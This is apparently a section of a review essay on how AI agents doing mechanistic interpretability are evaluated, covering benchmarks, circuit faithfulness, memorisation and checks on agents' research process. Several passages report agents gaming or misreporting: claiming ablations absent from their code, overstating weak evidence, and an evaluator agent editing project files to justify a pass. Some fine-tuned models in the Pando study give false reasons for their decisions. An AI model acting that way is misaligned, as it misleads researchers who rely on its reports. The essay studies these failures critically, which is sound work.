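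How much the criteria help depends on the tests. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans an average of 1.71 out of 2, the highest of the four models, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. In one case, HyVE proposed that a component of a spam detector combines information from earlier tokens. It then planned to disrupt the component and check that performance dropped, but performance could drop even if the component didn't combine anything.

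In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted a rule of behaviour instead of a circuit. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each based on one to four of ten listed facts, such as a car's price and colour. They then gave a language model ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and it proposed a rule to explain the decisions. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 more.

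With no tool, the predictions were 75.0% accurate. The best tool, a gradient method called relevance patching, raised this to 79.7%, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens made no real difference. Some of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and asking them for their reasons gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any tool. Others had learned to give false reasons, and asking them gave 73.1%, slightly worse than not asking.

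Zhong and colleagues also used an F1 score to measure whether each proposed rule named the right facts. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%, much more than it improved the predictions. For rules with four facts, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, while accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. An agent that ranked rules by predictive accuracy might therefore see little difference between a rule that names most of the right facts and one that doesn't, because wrong thresholds can spoil the predictions of both.

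### A direct test of faithfulness

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a ranking criterion itself. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. Some were edited versions of known or published circuits, and others came from four automatic search methods. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 texts by how closely its output probabilities matched the whole network's. Then they measured how often it gave the network's answer on 100 other texts. (For the task of comparing years, they counted correct answers instead.)

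On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness did worse on the new texts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. Many of these errors are tiny. Each text was run with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per text, a single changed answer moves the result by a third of a percentage point. Choosing circuits by faithfulness lost only one or two points on average, and some of the reversals are probably noise.

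Faithfulness was a less reliable guide when the ablated activations were replaced with zeros. It then ranked the worse of two discovered circuits higher in 41% of pairs. Among edited versions of the circuit for comparing years, it did so in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. But Geng and colleagues always ran the check on new texts with activations taken from other texts, so these errors partly reflect a disagreement between the two ablation methods. Miller and colleagues had already shown that such disagreements are common.

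Combining metrics would not have removed the problem, because three versions of faithfulness all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations, trying up to 50 selections per pair. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the texts used for the search and on new ones. The result would be more convincing with a control showing how often the same search can reverse a correct ranking.

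Matching the network's answers on new texts doesn't prove that a circuit is the right mechanism either. Geng and colleagues included ten InterpBench networks, and in nine of them, circuits from one search method matched the network more often on average than the planted circuit did, so ranking by this criterion would have put the planted circuit second. The margins were at most 2.5 points, and the searched circuits may have matched better because training penalises computation outside the planted circuit but doesn't forbid it.

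### Do artificial networks resemble trained ones?

The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have two components on average, and each component has one job, so "this component has no single role" is never the right answer. The networks also implement short programs. Testing on these networks would probably overstate the value of preferring simple explanations, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give simplicity.

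Some evidence suggests that results on artificial networks carry over badly to pretrained models. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Gemini had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, but it described only one of these components correctly, against eight for Claude and six for GPT-5.4. Gemini often described a component as helping to produce the answer because its output resembled the answer. One circuit is a small sample, but Geng and colleagues had far more data and found that faithfulness ranked the worse discovered circuit higher 18% of the time in pretrained models, against 9% in InterpBench's.

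Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on artificial cases are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is right if the planted case is easier in every respect. It may not be easier for sparse autoencoders, because the study used ones trained on the ordinary model, before fine-tuning added the rule.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries to avoid the choice between realism and a known answer by offering 35 models that process natural language and are also meant to supply an answer key.

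### Agreement with published findings

Researchers have studied a few trained networks closely enough that their findings can serve as something like an answer key. Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of circuits with 8 to 64 components. They had GPT-5 match each of their agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit, and the agent did fairly well. A one-shot pipeline given the same kinds of evidence, with randomly chosen patching experiments, also did fairly well, and the agent did not consistently outperform it despite making thousands of tool calls.

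The agent's own experiments may add little, or the test may be too coarse to detect what they add. The published analysis of the circuit for comparing years sorts its components into only two groups, so a random match would be right about half the time.

Some of the known answers are also doubtful. One of the six analyses supplied the "previous token" label that fitted its head so poorly. When Geng and colleagues tested another published circuit, for completing code documentation, it gave the network's answer on just 34% of new texts. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, treats recovering a published circuit as proof that an agent has captured the real mechanism, because people found that circuit without using the agent's reward. That independence is valuable, but the published circuit could still be wrong.

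Memorisation is another problem. Claude Opus 4.1, which powered both systems, can recite the Mary and John circuit, and the one-shot pipeline's description of head 9.9 used the published term "name mover". GPT-5, the judge, had also learned the circuit. The memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and most descriptions did not use the published terms.

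To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled each set of results and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. Claude was therefore not simply reciting from memory, because noise would not have affected that. The steady accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the pattern may still have been visible through the noise, or Claude may have filled the gaps from memory. A clearer test would present one head's results under another head's name. If Claude saw a duplicate token head's results labelled "head 9.9" and still described a name mover, it would be relying on memory.

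Agents are less likely to recall the answers from memory when no famous paper contains them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. For each concept, the agent picked the best match from 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B, and the benchmark compared its choice with an expert's. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at finding features that activate on the concept but not on similar texts, and the experts scored 98.9. The best agent scored 31.5 on whether amplifying the feature made the model express the concept, and the experts scored 57.8. The benchmark amplified the experts' features at a preset strength but limited the strength for other features to keep the text coherent, which may explain part of this gap.

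These agents ran on newer models than HyVE did but still misread their own results. For example, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese even though it had activated more strongly on an English sentence (4.5) than on a Portuguese one (3.8).

The expert's feature isn't always best, either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 to 85.0). But many other features activated more strongly on Portuguese text, so it scored 4 on a measure on which the expert's feature scores 100. Its average across the three measures was 31 points below the expert's. Tan and colleagues count it as a worse answer, but someone who only wanted to steer the model might prefer it.

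### Exchanging heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchanged the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that decide what it writes (OV), and averaged the effects:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the exchange moves the model's next-token probabilities. A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. If a is a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, the head's silhouette score is

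s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, a head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores on the five tasks tested. The last column shows how closely a grouping's score tracked its agreement with the experts' groups, where 1 means that groupings with higher scores always agreed more with the experts and 0 means no relationship.

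| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

In GPT-2 small, the correlation of 0.74 means that, ignoring ties, the grouping with the better silhouette score was also closer to the experts' in about 87% of pairs. In Pythia-160M, the figure is 52%, just above the 50% expected by chance. The doubtful "previous token" label also came from Pythia-160M, so the problem may be in the experts' groups rather than the swap test, but we can't tell which from the correlation.

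The swap test could help an agent choose between groupings of the same heads. It can't rank descriptions, because a group of name movers would get the same score if the agent called them verb detectors. It may also group heads simply because they have little effect. Exchanging two backup name movers on ordinary sentences might change almost nothing, but so might exchanging two heads irrelevant to the task.

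### Does it matter how the agent got there?

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they defend it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but the daydream isn't evidence for or against the structure. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter whether an agent remembered a circuit or worked it out, as long as it then tests the hypothesis properly.

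The way an agent tests a hypothesis is part of the justification for it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim earns support only by passing a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Suppose a true hypothesis passes a test 90% of the time and a false one passes 10% of the time. A single pass then favours the hypothesis by nine to one. If the agent runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, a false hypothesis will pass at least once 65% of the time, and a true one almost always will. The reported pass then favours the hypothesis by only about 1.5 to one, although the report may be worded identically.

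*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim after it fails. A second safeguard is to check how the agent tested its answer, because the answer alone may not show this. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running on the same model, on 31 of the AgenticInterpBench tasks. Each identified about 77% of the tasks, but Claude Code performed a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it guessed from the examples without loading the network.

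MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe, is an agent that checks how other researchers, human or artificial, reached their conclusions. It reads a project's plan, code, data and report, and works through yes-or-no checklists on three subjects:

- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh attempt by an agent that hasn't seen the report gives the same results.
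- Generalisability: whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task.

Generalisability matters because explanations tested only on the data that produced them can create an illusion of understanding, as *Position* (2026) argues.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. The tool found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had not. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. In its report on the Mary and John task, one agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the network's performance. Another project presented a circuit as important even though disabling it did less damage than disabling random components.

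Other cases involved no real test. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier post about the work, reports that agents claimed to have run ablations that were not in their code. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) described a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on a list. The post also recommends keeping an agent's detours, which human papers usually leave out. Mayo's criterion gives another reason to keep them, because nobody can judge how severe a test was without knowing how many others the agent tried.

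Without running the code, MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, partly because it marked too many items as failures. The full version may also do this, because an item passes only if it passes in three separate runs. If each run wrongly fails 5% of sound items, and the errors are independent, the combined verdict will wrongly fail about 14%. Some of the 51 extra failures could therefore be false alarms. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three had co-written the paper. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Tan conceded in the talk that the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

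One way to do this would be to plant known errors in research projects, as InterpBench plants known circuits in networks. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents by giving them the central claims of 16 interpretability papers, but not the papers themselves. People and language models then graded the experiments each agent ran to check the claims. The paper's own system came first, with human graders giving it 83% to 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis. But every claim came from a published paper, so an agent that confirmed whatever it was told would seldom contradict the source. Adding claims known to be false would improve the test by measuring how often an agent's experiments pass a false hypothesis, which should be rare if those experiments are severe tests.
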